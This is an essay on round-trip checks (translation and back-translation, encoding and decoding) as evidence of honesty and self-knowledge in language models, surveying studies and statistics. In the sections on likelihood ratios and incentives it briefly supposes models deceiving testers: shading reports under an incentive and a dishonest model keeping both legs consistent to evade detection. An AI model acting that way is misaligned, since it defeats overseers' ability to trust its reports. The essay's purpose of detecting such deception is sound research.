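# Round-trip consistency checks as evidence of honesty and self-knowledge in language models

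## What is a round-trip check, and why would it bear on honesty or self-knowledge?

A round-trip check asks a system to transform a piece of material and then undo the transformation, and compares the result with the original. Survey researchers have used it to test translators for more than half a century. More recently it has been used to test language models, partly because the original serves as the answer key. A model can translate a paragraph and translate it back, describe a piece of code and then write code from the description, or edit a file and reverse the edit. Failure to recover the original may reflect only a lack of skill, but it could also suggest that the model didn't mean what it wrote in the intermediate step, or doesn't know how it came to write it.

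Mark Twain published an early round-trip translation as a joke. In 1872 the *Revue des Deux Mondes* printed his story about a jumping frog in French. In *Sketches New and Old, Part 1*, Twain (1875) printed his original, the French, and his own word-for-word translation of the French back into English. In the original, a gambler tells a stranger who asks about his box that it might hold a parrot or a canary but holds only a frog. The French has "un perroquet ou un serin", which Twain translates as "a paroquet, or a syringe". *Serin* does mean canary (a syringe is a *seringue*), so the French translator was right and Twain introduced the error when translating back. The French also correctly renders God's "inf'nite mercy", which Twain turns into "infinite misery". He ends by complaining that the French translation misrepresented him.

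Sometimes he has a point. His story includes a dog that lost its hind legs to a circular saw. In the French version, somebody sawed them off, with no mention of a circular saw, so nobody translating it back could have known what sort of saw it was.

Some notation helps here. Write $x$ for the original, $f$ for the forward leg (the transformation), and $g$ for the return leg (the attempt to undo it). The message in the middle is $y = f(x)$, and the check measures

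$$d(x,\, g(f(x))),$$

where $d$ is some distance between two texts, programs or images. This distance is the reconstruction error. The syringe and the missing saw both add to it, and nothing in the total separates them. To find out which leg failed, a tester needs a reference decoder, meaning an independent and trusted way of doing the return leg. For Twain's frog, anybody who reads French well would do.

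The French translation could have kept the saw, so that error was avoidable. In other cases the middle message cannot hold everything in the original, and even a perfectly consistent system will make some error. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 models on a round trip from numbers to probability words and back. A model that uses only a handful of words cannot recover every number between 0 and 100, so the paper calculates the minimum possible error for each model.

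*ConsistencyChecker* (Hong, Yu and You, 2025) used a present-day version of Twain's exercise. One model wrote complicated 400-word news paragraphs. The model under test translated each paragraph into another language, typically French, Spanish or German, and back again, then repeated this on the result until it had made three round trips. For $d$, the paper used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that put texts of similar meaning close together. It applied the same scheme to code, for instance by asking a model to rewrite a multiplication as repeated addition and then change it back, and compared what the programs returned on a shared set of inputs. The choice of $d$ matters a good deal, because a paragraph that comes back with every sentence reworded fails a test of exact match but may pass a test of meaning.

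### Where the checks came from

Back-translation, translating a translation back into its source language, is the oldest of the relevant methods. Coulthard (2013), in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*, describes an early survey in Laos whose author could not find anyone to translate English into Lao, and so used Thai as an intermediate language in both directions. The psychologist Richard Brislin later made the method famous with *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (1970), for which 94 bilinguals at the University of Guam, with ten languages among them, translated or back-translated six essays. In the procedure Brislin described, one bilingual translates and a second translates back "blindly", without seeing the original.

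If the two versions in the source language match, Brislin wrote, this would "suggest" that the translation is equivalent to the original. Coulthard sets out the three reasons Brislin gave for caution:

- The two translators may share a rule for swapping a pair of words that are not really equivalent. His example was *amigo* and *friend*.
- A clever back-translator may make sense of a poor translation.
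- The forward translator may have kept the grammar of the source language, which makes the way back easy and leaves the translation useless for questioning people who speak only the target language.

The *amigo* rule is a small example of a private code. The two legs share a convention, so the second can recover the original even though a reader would not get the same meaning from the middle message. The risk of such a code presumably grows when one model does both legs.

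And what did Brislin make of a mismatch? He thought it gave "some insight into the competence of his translators", and advised the researcher to sit down with the two bilinguals and clear up the errors. Their sincerity did not come into it. (Coulthard, himself a translator, argues that nobody has ever demonstrated the value of the extra step even for judging translations.)

Machine translation researchers later used the term "back-translation" for a way of making training data. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) used a German-to-English system to translate 3.6 million German sentences that had no English counterpart. They paired each machine-made English sentence with the German sentence it came from, and trained an English-to-German system on the pairs. Its scores rose by 2.8 to 3.4 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap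 with human translations. This kind of back-translation is not a check, because nobody compares the result with an original, so a paper with "back-translation" in its title may be about either a check or a way of making training data.

Cycle consistency is the requirement that two mappings in opposite directions return the original. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, made it a training objective for images. Suppose someone has a pile of horse photographs and a pile of zebra photographs, with no horse matched to any zebra, and wants a network $G$ that turns horses into zebras. A second network can learn to spot fake zebras, and $G$ can learn to fool it. But this leaves far too much freedom, because $G$ could pair horses with zebras at random and still produce convincing zebras. So Zhu and colleagues trained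 a reverse mapping $F$ as well and added a penalty for failed round trips in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_y\,\|G(F(y)) - y\|_1 .$$

Each term is the absolute pixel difference between an original image and its reconstruction, averaged over images. Because training reduces this reconstruction error, a low value is less surprising here than in Brislin's work, where the error was only measured afterwards. Zhu and colleagues explain their idea with a sentence translated from English to French and back, and they cite Brislin and, "humorously", Mark Twain as earlier examples.

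Comparing repeated answers to see whether they agree is not a round-trip check, because no step works back from an answer to the question. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, asked a model the same question 40 times, let it reason in writing each time, and took the most common final answer. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model at the time, from 56.5% to 74.4%. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even quite different ones, agree on a final answer more often than incorrect ones do.

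Wang and colleagues called the method self-consistency, and the term now covers nearly any agreement among a model's own outputs, whether across samples, rewordings, tasks or directions. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the broadest definition, in which a tester chooses a group of related inputs, collects the model's outputs, and scores them together with a function that is high when the outputs stand in the right relation to one another. A round trip fits this definition, since the required relation is that the second output equals the first input. But it catches different failures from repeated sampling. Hong and colleagues point out that checking agreement on a single prompt can miss a meaning that drifts a little at each step of a chain.

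### Competence, truthfulness, honesty and self-knowledge

The *serin* example can show what a failed round trip might be evidence of if we replace Twain with an ordinary translator. Her editor wants the French translated into English and an explanation of how she chose each word.

Competence is the ability to do the task, in this case to get from *serin* to "canary". Truthfulness is saying what is true. Honesty is saying what one believes, and not trying to create beliefs one takes to be false. If the translator takes a *serin* for a syringe and writes "syringe", she is wrong and entirely honest. If she knows it is a canary and writes "syringe" to embarrass her publisher, she is competent and dishonest. She might also believe it means a syringe, want to mislead, and write "canary", in which case she has told the truth dishonestly. (Twain presumably knew what he was doing. Since his readers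 were in on the joke, his syringe was neither a mistake nor a lie.)

The translator may also explain her word choice to the editor. An explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced the output, and self-knowledge is a correct grasp of one's own states, abilities and workings. Suppose she wrote "canary" because the parrot earlier in the sentence made her think of cage birds, but she tells the editor that she learned the word at school. The translation is fine, but the explanation is unfaithful. If she believes the school story, she is honest but lacks self-knowledge on this point, whereas if she remembers the parrot's influence, she has the self-knowledge and is lying. She could also give the right explanation without looking inward, by reasoning that translators generally rely on neighbouring words. That explanation would be faithful, but the editor could have worked it out from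 the same page. Privileged access is stronger than this, because it means having a way of knowing about oneself that is more reliable than what an outside observer could achieve with the same evidence and effort.

Competence at round trips consists of separate skills. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) scored models separately on writing a nested expression out in prose and on recovering the expression from the prose. Recovery scores correlated almost perfectly with MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge (rank correlation 0.98). Writing scores correlated much less closely with the standard benchmarks, at 0.47 to 0.89. One model, Phi-4, ranked third at recovering arithmetic and last of fourteen at recovering logic. So a round trip can fail for reasons unrelated to honesty, such as when a model reads well but writes poorly, or handles one kind of material worse than another.

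The translator's case relies on the word "believes", and it is not obvious what should replace that word for a language model. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 AI safety researchers and officials, offers a workable answer. Researchers can sometimes tell from a network's internal activity what the system assesses as true or false. When they can, the system is dishonest if it states something it assesses as false, and incompetent if it states something false that it assesses as true. When they cannot, the document calls honesty "operationally undefined".

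That standard is hard for a round trip to meet, because the three texts it yields, $x$, $y$ and $g(y)$, don't show what the model assessed as true while it produced $y$. A round trip could still be indirect evidence about honesty, but someone would have to explain how failing to recover $x$ is connected to a lack of belief or a lack of knowledge.

### Two inferences from a failed round trip

Two connections suggest themselves, one for honesty and understanding and one for self-knowledge:

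1. It cannot undo its own work, so it did not mean or understand what it said.
2. It cannot undo its own work, so it has no access to how it did it.

Being able to go both ways between words and what they stand for is a decent part of what people mean by understanding. Somebody who writes "canary" and means it will still know what it refers to when they read it next week, while somebody who copied *serin* out of a phrasebook may not. Similarly, a pupil who can recite a proof but cannot tell from the recited lines which theorem they prove has memorized the words without understanding them. Pres and colleagues illustrate something similar with a model that agrees when one user suggests the food additive MSG is harmful and agrees again when another suggests it is safe, so its two answers cannot both express one settled view.

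That seems right, but the two MSG questions are about the same fact, while the two legs of a round trip are different tasks. A translator can be good at translating into French and bad at translating out of it without contradicting herself. The first inference also conflates meaning something, which is a matter of honesty, with understanding it, which is a matter of competence, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

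The second inference draws on the experience of retracing one's steps. An editor who remembers which commas she struck out can put them back, and if she can't, the natural guess is that she wasn't paying attention when she struck them out. Pres and colleagues give the most developed argument for tying consistency to self-knowledge in models. They treat introspection as agreement between a model's actual responses and its own description of them, such as a statement that it would refuse one request and accept another. If the model then behaves differently, its self-description was wrong on that point, almost by definition. A plain round trip, however, includes no self-description. On the return leg, the model is asked only to recover the original, not to describe what it did on the forward leg, so a failure doesn't contradict anything the model said about itself.

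Neither inference has to hold without exception to be useful. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose models without access to their own workings failed a certain round trip 60% of the time, and models with access failed it 20% of the time. A failure would then favour "no access" by three to one, while a pass would favour "access" by only two to one (80% against 40%). If both sorts of model failed 60% of the time, neither result would be evidence about access, however absurd the reconstruction looked.

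On the return leg, the clerk and the editor have access through memory, but a language model normally carries no memory from one call to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, its current guide for programmers building on Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning that the programmer sends the full conversation again with every request. (A beta feature called message threads can keep the conversation between requests, but a thread expires five minutes after its last use.) So when a tester puts $y$ into a fresh call and asks for $x$, the return leg has the text of $y$, the instruction, and the same trained network that did the forward leg, but no record of the forward leg. The model is then more like a second clerk with the same training than like the original clerk.

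Running both legs in one conversation gives the model something like a memory, but it also lets the model copy $x$ from the text on the return leg. Brislin's second translator did not see the original, which prevented the same shortcut. With the legs in separate calls, a model can still be good at guessing what it would have started from, much as an author can often reconstruct a line she has crossed out and forgotten. The model would be guessing from its habits, and another model that had studied those habits might guess just as well.

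## When does a failed round trip count against a model?

A failed round trip counts against a model only to the extent that an honest model that understands its own workings well would have passed. Often, even such a model would have failed. The middle message may contain too little information to rebuild the original, or enough information but in a form that would take years of computing to decode. The model may also have drawn an unlucky sample or be bad at one of the two steps. Any of these can cause a reconstruction error without the model stating anything it considers false.

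### Messages that hold too little

A model that condenses a forty-page lease into one paragraph cannot reconstruct the lease from that paragraph, because many different leases have the same fair summary.

The number of possible messages limits how often a round trip can succeed. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely originals and the forward leg can produce only $M$ different messages. The return leg picks one original for each message, so at most $M$ of the $N$ can come back correctly, and the success rate cannot exceed $M/N$. A speaker with eleven words for probability, however sincere or introspective, can return at most eleven of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100 exactly, or about 11%.

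The general rule is the data processing inequality, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives as background to a theory of information for observers with limited computing power. For a round trip it reads

$$I(x;\, g(y)) \le I(x;\, y),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. The reconstruction can reveal no more about the original than the middle message did. (A return leg can look as if it had beaten this rule. Most leases have a clause about late rent, so a model may restore the clause from general knowledge although the summary never mentioned it.)

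A summary can mislead by omission, for example by leaving out the clause that lets the landlord double the rent. But every harmless omission also increases the reconstruction error, and if $d$ measures text overlap, omitting a four-page schedule of fixtures increases it far more than omitting a sentence about the rent.

### Inverses that are hard to compute

Multiplying two prime numbers loses no information except their order, because only one pair of primes has that product, but recovering the primes can take far more computation. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes a September 2026 run in which Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors. Factoring one 896-bit number (about 270 digits) took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or years of work for a single graphics processor. A computer can multiply the factors back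 together in a tiny fraction of a second.

Cryptographers call a function one-way if it is easy to compute and hard to invert. In the definition that *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) uses, every efficient algorithm $A$ must satisfy

$$\Pr\big[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)\big] \le \epsilon(n)$$

for a random $n$-bit input $x$, where $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $n$. The algorithm doesn't even have to find the original $x$. Any input with the same output will do, so the difficulty isn't that the message is ambiguous.

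Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, by showing that they differ. Opinions about which functions qualify can also change. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. So "hard" here has to mean hard by published methods.

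If one-way functions do exist, a model can be right about the forward leg only at the price of being inconsistent about the return leg. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* contains a proof of this. A model whose two directions agree has to obey Bayes' theorem,

$$P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

No efficient model can both give the correct $P(y \mid x)$ for a one-way function and obey the equation. If one did, anybody could invert the function by giving the model $y$ and sampling an $x$, which the definition of a one-way function rules out. The researchers also trained a transformer, the usual kind of language-model network, on eight steps of a simple grid pattern that mathematicians believe to be one-way. Its predictions reached the theoretical optimum in the forward direction but not in reverse.

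Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, tested multiplication. They took 100 million pairs of primes below 100,000, wrote each pair out with its product, and trained one GPT-2-sized network to read the strings forwards and another backwards. Identifying the larger prime takes about 13 bits of information, and the backward network recovered less than one bit from the product. Once it had the larger prime, it predicted the smaller one almost perfectly, because that only takes division.

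The experiment shows what is hard for a small network to learn when it has to answer at once, which is a much weaker kind of difficulty than cryptographic hardness. The forward network never learned to multiply perfectly either, and a laptop can factor a ten-digit product by trial division almost instantly. A model that can write and run a program on the return leg would easily factor these numbers, but would still struggle with Weis's.

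In *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) show how to turn almost any hard problem into a function that is easy to run but hard to invert. The function takes a puzzle and its solution, checks the solution, and returns only the puzzle, so inverting it requires solving the puzzle.

A model that cannot undo its work may still have access to how it did it, because some operations are hard to reverse. A schoolchild can describe every step of long multiplication, including the carried digits, and still be unable to factor the answer, because knowing how to multiply doesn't give her a method for factoring.

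### Bad luck and weak legs

Language models normally pick each word at random, in proportion to probabilities that the network computes. This sampling lowers accuracy even when the probabilities are exactly right. Suppose a middle message has a 70% chance of having come from one original and a 30% chance of having come from another. A model that always picks the likelier original on the return leg succeeds 70% of the time. A model that samples using the same probabilities succeeds only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time. Testers can repeat each trip and average the results, or turn sampling off, as *The Communication Bottleneck* did.

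Their experiment also shows how one weak leg can make a round trip fail. The models rewrote arithmetic expressions as word problems without mathematical symbols, and the researchers tried every pairing of writer and reader. When Google's Gemma-3-27B did both jobs, it recovered 4.3% of the expressions. The weak leg was Gemma's writing, since Gemini-3.1-Pro, a much stronger Google model, recovered only 4.4% of the expressions from Gemma's word problems. Gemma read tolerably well, recovering 64.8% when Gemini wrote the problems. A tester who saw only the 4.3% might instead conclude that Gemma has no idea what its own word problems mean.

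After the researchers trained Gemma on about 3,600 examples in both directions, its success with its own word problems rose from about 5% to about 85%. This is close to a best case, because the training expressions had the same operators and shapes as the test expressions, with different letters and numbers. The improvement suggests that most of the earlier failures came from a missing skill rather than insincerity, since a few thousand exercises are more likely to fix a missing skill.

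Small weaknesses also add up. If each leg succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the other, then

$$0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.90 \quad\text{per round trip, and}\quad 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36 \quad\text{after ten}.$$

A model can corrupt nearly two thirds of its documents over ten round trips while doing each step as well as most people would hope. A model that corrupts half of them could be getting each of the twenty steps right 96.6% of the time.

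How many documents survive repeated round trips depends on whether the failures are independent. If the model always fails on the same 5% of documents and never on the rest, 95% survive ten round trips, the same as survive one. Real models presumably fall somewhere between this case and full independence, and a tester can tell roughly where by plotting survival against the number of trips. Independent failures would produce a steady decline, whereas an early drop followed by a plateau suggests that certain documents are hard.

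### Finding the leg that failed

A tester can find out which leg is at fault by replacing one leg at a time with a trusted reference. If a reference decoder can't recover the original from the model's message, the fault is in the model's forward leg, or the message could never have held enough information. If the model can't recover the original from a correct message produced by a reference encoder, the fault is in its return leg.

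Lossless compression is well suited to testing each leg of a round trip separately, because a short program can do either one. Maveli and colleagues used such programs for four compression methods and scored the legs separately. With one of these methods, arithmetic coding, the open model QwQ-32B encoded 27.6% of texts correctly in at least one of five attempts but decoded only 2.3%. The model appears to be much better at encoding than decoding.

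The paper's reference program may be partly responsible, though. Arithmetic coding turns a whole text into one number between 0 and 1, and the program stores that number as an ordinary floating-point value with about 53 significant bits. At four or five bits per character, that is enough for about a dozen characters of a typical log line, while the test texts run to several hundred. The decoder also gets a count of each character, but not their order. Maveli and colleagues attribute the poor decoding to fragile arithmetic, but some of it was probably unavoidable on the longer texts, because the stored number didn't hold enough information to recover them.

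No perfect reference encoder or decoder exists for prose, so *The Communication Bottleneck* uses two substitutes. The substitute for the encoder is a program that prints each expression in a lossless bracketed notation. The larger Qwen3 models recovered 85% to 88% of expressions from this notation, but at most about 70% from the best prose that any model wrote for them. The gap of 18 to 20 points is the accuracy lost by putting the expressions into words.

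The study used a panel of all 16 models as the reference decoder. If at least one reader recovered the expression from a word problem, the study treated the word problem as sound and attributed any other reader's failure to that reader. If no reader recovered it, the study attributed the failure to the writer. By this rule, at least 73.6% of failures began on the forward leg. This figure is a minimum for the panel because each additional reader might recover an expression that the others missed. With smaller panels, the share attributed to the writer was as high as 91.1%.

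An average like this can mislead anyone judging a particular model, because weak writers produced most of the failures. When a frontier model wrote, the readers caused 60% to 97% of the failures.

The panel can also separate two kinds of bad message. Sometimes the readers disagreed, which suggests that the text was garbled. At other times they agreed on a wrong expression, so the text was clear but described something else. Both a lie and an accidental error, such as a misplaced bracket, would produce this second result.

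Models had no great advantage in reading messages they had written themselves. The best pairing was Gemini-3.1-Pro reading GPT-5, at 92.9%, slightly ahead of GPT-5 reading itself, at 91.3%. So when a model can't recover the original from its own message, we shouldn't assume that having written the message made the task easy.

### Numbers into words and back

To judge a reconstruction error, we need to know what error to expect from a model that does nothing useful and from one that does everything right. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* provides both reference points, and some of its numbers look quite different when compared with them.

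The researchers gave each of 19 models a whole number from 0 to 100, explained that it was a probability, and asked for the one word or short phrase that best described it. In a separate call, they gave the model its own answer and asked what number it stood for. A model that turns 43 into "somewhat unlikely" and then turns that phrase into 35 has an error of 8. The researchers drew 30 numbers at random, 26 of them distinct, and ran the round trip five times for each draw, making 150 trials per model.

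The score to beat is an average error of 25, because a model can achieve that while ignoring the number it is given. If it always answers "even chance" and always reads that back as 50, its error ranges evenly from 0 to 50 and averages 25. Random guessing is a weaker baseline, since two unrelated random numbers between 0 and 100 lie 33.3 apart on average.

At the other end is the unavoidable error. Suppose a model only ever returns $k$ different numbers but uses them as well as possible. It divides the scale into $k$ equal stretches, each of width $w = 100/k$, and returns the midpoint of the stretch that contains the original. Within a stretch, the distance to the midpoint ranges evenly from 0 to $w/2$, so its average is $w/4$, and

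$$\text{floor}(k) = \frac{w}{4} = \frac{25}{k}.$$

With $k = 1$ this gives 25 again, the score of the model that always answers 50.

The third tool is a permutation test. The researchers kept a model's 150 starting numbers and its 150 returned numbers, shuffled which went with which 5,000 times, and counted how often a shuffled pairing had an error as low as the real one. If that happens often, the returned numbers may have nothing to do with the starting numbers. Here are ten of the 19 models:

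| Model | Distinct values ($k$) | Floor ($25/k$) | Average error | Share of shuffles at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 | below 0.0001 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.78 | 5.02 | below 0.0001 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 | below 0.0001 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 2.08 | 12.81 | below 0.0001 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.79 | 15.02 | below 0.0001 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20 | 1.25 | 20.69 | below 0.0001 |
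| Qwen-14B | 8 | 3.12 | 26.31 | 0.0001 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.50 | 26.77 | below 0.0001 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 | 0.1024 |
| Llama3-8B | 12 | 2.08 | 27.71 | 0.0090 |

GPT-5.5 had the lowest error, less than three points above its floor. The four models with the highest error did no better than always answering 50. Of these, only Mistral-7B was indistinguishable from chance under both corrections for running 19 tests. Llama3-8B had a higher error than Mistral-7B but was distinguishable from chance under the more lenient correction.

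GPT-5.4 nano did worse than a model that ignores the question but clearly better than chance, which can happen when a model sometimes misreads the scale. If an otherwise perfect model read the scale upside down half the time, its error would be 0 when it had the scale the right way up and average 50 when it didn't, or 25 overall. Shuffling its answers would raise the error to about 33, because they spread over the whole scale. The model would therefore beat chance but score no better than one that ignores the question. GPT-5.4 nano may be a bit like this. When the researchers asked it to explain its numbers, it sometimes put "impossible" near 0 and sometimes at 50, and in at least one trial it turned the scale over and answered 90.

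Some of Gemma4 8B's error instead came from sampling noise in the forward step, from number to word. Given the same starting number five times, it typically chose about three different words, while GPT-5.4 nearly always chose the same one.

The baselines are less exact than they appear in the table. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 over the whole scale, but on a particular draw of 30 numbers the error could easily be two or three points higher or lower. So an error of 26 or 27 doesn't establish that a model is worse than the constant answer. A model that gives inconsistent readings also returns more distinct values, which raises the count $k$ and lowers the model's floor, so part of what looks like a rich vocabulary may be noise.

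The more interesting weakness is in the floor. It assumes that the $k$ values are evenly spaced, and nobody talks that way. Take a speaker with three expressions, "very unlikely" for 5, "even chance" for 50 and "very likely" for 95, who always picks the nearest and always reads it back as the same number. No speaker could be more consistent. For values $v_1 < \dots < v_k$, the average error of such a speaker is

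$$\frac{1}{100}\left[\frac{v_1^2}{2} + \frac{(100 - v_k)^2}{2} + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \frac{(v_{i+1} - v_i)^2}{4}\right].$$

The first two terms cover the ends of the scale and the sum covers the gaps between neighbouring values. For 5, 50 and 95 the bracket comes to $12.5 + 12.5 + 506.25 + 506.25 = 1037.5$, so the unavoidable error is about 10.4, compared with 8.3 from the formula $25/k$. To reach 8.3, the speaker would need expressions for 16.7, 50 and 83.3, which would be unnatural when talking about the weather.

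In the main text, the researchers treat everything above the floor as genuine inconsistency, but in their appendix they correctly acknowledge that badly placed values also raise the error. This matters little for Mistral-7B, whose error is 24 points above its floor, but it could account for some of GPT-5.5's 2.8. To compute a fairer floor, they could ask each model separately what each of its words means and put those values into the longer formula. That floor would still assume that the speaker always picks the nearest word. Someone who reserves "certain" for exactly 100 and describes 98 as "very likely" is arguably more careful, but will have a larger error.

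None of these errors looks like dishonesty. The task gave the models no reason to mislead, and the worst scores came from small models. A low error wouldn't have shown honesty either, since a model that used "likely" for 10 and read it back as 10 would score perfectly.

### How far a failure should move a suspicion

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dishonest. Suppose also that dishonest models fail a certain round trip 50% of the time and honest ones 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a failure is $0.5/0.4 = 1.25$. The odds of dishonesty begin at 1 to 9 and become 1.25 to 9, so

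$$P(\text{dishonest} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.05}{0.41} \approx 12\%.$$

A pass would lower it to about 8.5%. The tester has learned almost nothing, even though half of all dishonest models fail.

Repeating the test doesn't reliably fix this. Ten failures in a row would multiply the odds of dishonesty by $1.25^{10}$, or about 9, and bring them to roughly even, but only if the failures are independent given the model's honesty. They rarely are, because a model that is weak at one leg of the round trip will fail all ten for the same reason. A larger problem is that honest models don't all fail at the same rate. In *The Communication Bottleneck*, where again nothing rewarded deception, the models' success at reading their own word problems ranged from 0% to 91.3%. A thousand trials would measure a model's failure rate precisely but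 wouldn't show whether that rate is normal for an honest model of its ability.

Round trips can be much better at detecting plain mistakes. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) applied back-translation to 3,000 English translations from Pali, an ancient language of Buddhist scripture. Flagging the 600 translations whose back-translations least resembled the original caught 139 of the errors that a panel had judged to be major, or 67.1%. That implies about 207 major errors, and 461 false alarms among the other 2,793 translations, a rate of 16.5%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 4, and a flag raises the chance of a major error from 7% to 23%.

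The researchers deliberately included many risky passages in the sample, which makes the errors easier to rank, so the ratio might be lower on ordinary material. A score based only on how unusual the Pali was and how much the translation differed from the others, without back-translation, caught 147 errors. The ratio of 4 is also for whether a translation is bad. The ratio for whether the translator is dishonest could still be close to 1, since honest translators make bad translations too.

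The most direct way to raise the ratio for dishonesty is to make failure rare for honest models. A tester can choose a task whose middle message loses no information and whose inverse is easy, then use references to confirm that the model is good at each leg. If each leg works 99% of the time, an honest model fails about 2% of round trips. If dishonest models still failed half the time, the ratio would be 25, and the same 10% suspicion would rise to about 74%. The 50% figure also needs evidence, because a carefully dishonest model might keep its two legs consistent and fail no more often than an honest one.

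A tester can also compare how often a model fails on similar documents when it has something to gain from misreporting them and when it doesn't. Lost information, a difficult reverse step and poor skill at either step should affect both conditions about equally. If the model fails 10% of the time without the incentive and 40% with it, lack of skill doesn't readily explain the difference. The documents and instructions must be equally difficult in both conditions, or the comparison will measure the difference in difficulty instead.

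The direction of the errors can also help distinguish random slips from deliberate shading. Random slips should fall in both directions, whereas a model that shades a sales forecast upwards will tend to err upwards. But consistent errors in one direction don't prove a motive. The models in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than people do on average, though they had no incentive to. To infer a motive, a tester would want to see the errors change direction when the incentive is reversed.

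## How well do models undo their own translations, code descriptions and edits?

Models can fail a round trip without any motive, and knowing how often they do helps in judging whether a failure reflects one. Researchers have measured this for translation, code and document editing. Models undo short and familiar transformations well but lose a good deal of the original on long documents and rare languages.

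### Translation

Brislin wanted to know whether a particular questionnaire was sound, whereas machine translation researchers hoped to rank translation systems without paying for reference translations. Harold Somers tested the idea in *Round-Trip Translation: What Is It Good For?* (2005) and found round trips a poor guide. Translating back can introduce errors that the first translation didn't have. As Brislin had warned, it can also hide flaws in the first translation, such as clumsy phrasing or the wrong level of formality.

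*Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) attributes the old results to copying. Older statistical systems left unknown words untranslated. A system that had never seen "syringe" would copy the English word into the French sentence, then copy it again on the way back because it wasn't a French word the system knew. The word would return unchanged without ever being translated. A better system might find the correct French word but translate it back as "needle", and so score lower. Once Zhuo and colleagues removed the copying, round-trip scores followed the quality of the forward translation much more closely.

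Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge accept this reply in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026). They cite it, along with *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020), as grounds for using the method on current models. Their main result is a rank correlation of 0.94 between round-trip scores and user ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote on models' answers. Two popular multilingual benchmarks, one of mathematics problems and the other of exam questions, had correlations of −0.09 and −0.26 with the same ratings.

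The comparison covered six models, or really three models in two versions each, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. With $n = 6$, and $d$ now standing for the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.94$$

when the two rankings differ by a single swap of neighbours. Only 6 of the 720 possible orderings agree this well or better, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Still, six is a small number, and LMArena users aren't rating translations. They ask for all sorts of things in their own languages and say which answer they prefer. The correlation suggests that models which are good at round trips are also good to use in those languages, which is some way from showing that a particular translation was accurate.

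The full benchmark, called Lost in Translation, is harder. Models translate 200 English texts along eight routes, each passing through four languages before returning to English. Another model compares the result with the original, deducting 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text passes if it scores at least 80. Google's Gemini-3-Flash passed 98% of the time on the route through Romanian, Hungarian, German and Polish, but only 40% of the time on the route through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani, where no other model got above 15%.

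Gemini does better on each step than the 40% suggests. Four of the five steps on that route go into or out of Quechua or Guarani. If those four steps caused all the failures, independently and equally often, Gemini would get each one right about 80% of the time, since $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. Skorobogat and colleagues treat the failures as evidence about how well models write in a language. But a model also has to read its own Quechua to translate out of it, and the scores don't separate reading errors from writing errors.

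Informal text was the hardest category. The average model passed 31% of informal passages, compared with 62% of passages that tested plain meaning. Slang that comes back as standard English keeps its meaning but loses its tone, so it will score lower if the judge considers tone.

To answer Somers, Skorobogat and colleagues also wrote 60 awkward sentences full of idioms, ambiguous words and misleading grammar, and ran them through the same eight translation routes. Models ranked much as they had on the main benchmark, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.96 depending on the category. This doesn't really answer the objection, because both tests are round trips and would miss the same errors, which someone would have to find by reading the intermediate translations. Their more relevant observation is that frontier models told to translate faithfully tended to reproduce awkward phrasing instead of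 tidying it up, so the return translation probably hides fewer errors than Brislin's clever back-translator did.

The evidence for round-trip checks is better for ranking translation systems than for judging single translations. Hong and colleagues found that their ConsistencyChecker scores had a correlation above 0.7 with the automatic ranking from the 2024 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. Averaging over many texts helps because chance errors in translating back partly cancel out. That isn't possible with a single text, and most of the Pali translations that back-translation flagged had no major error.

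### Code and compression

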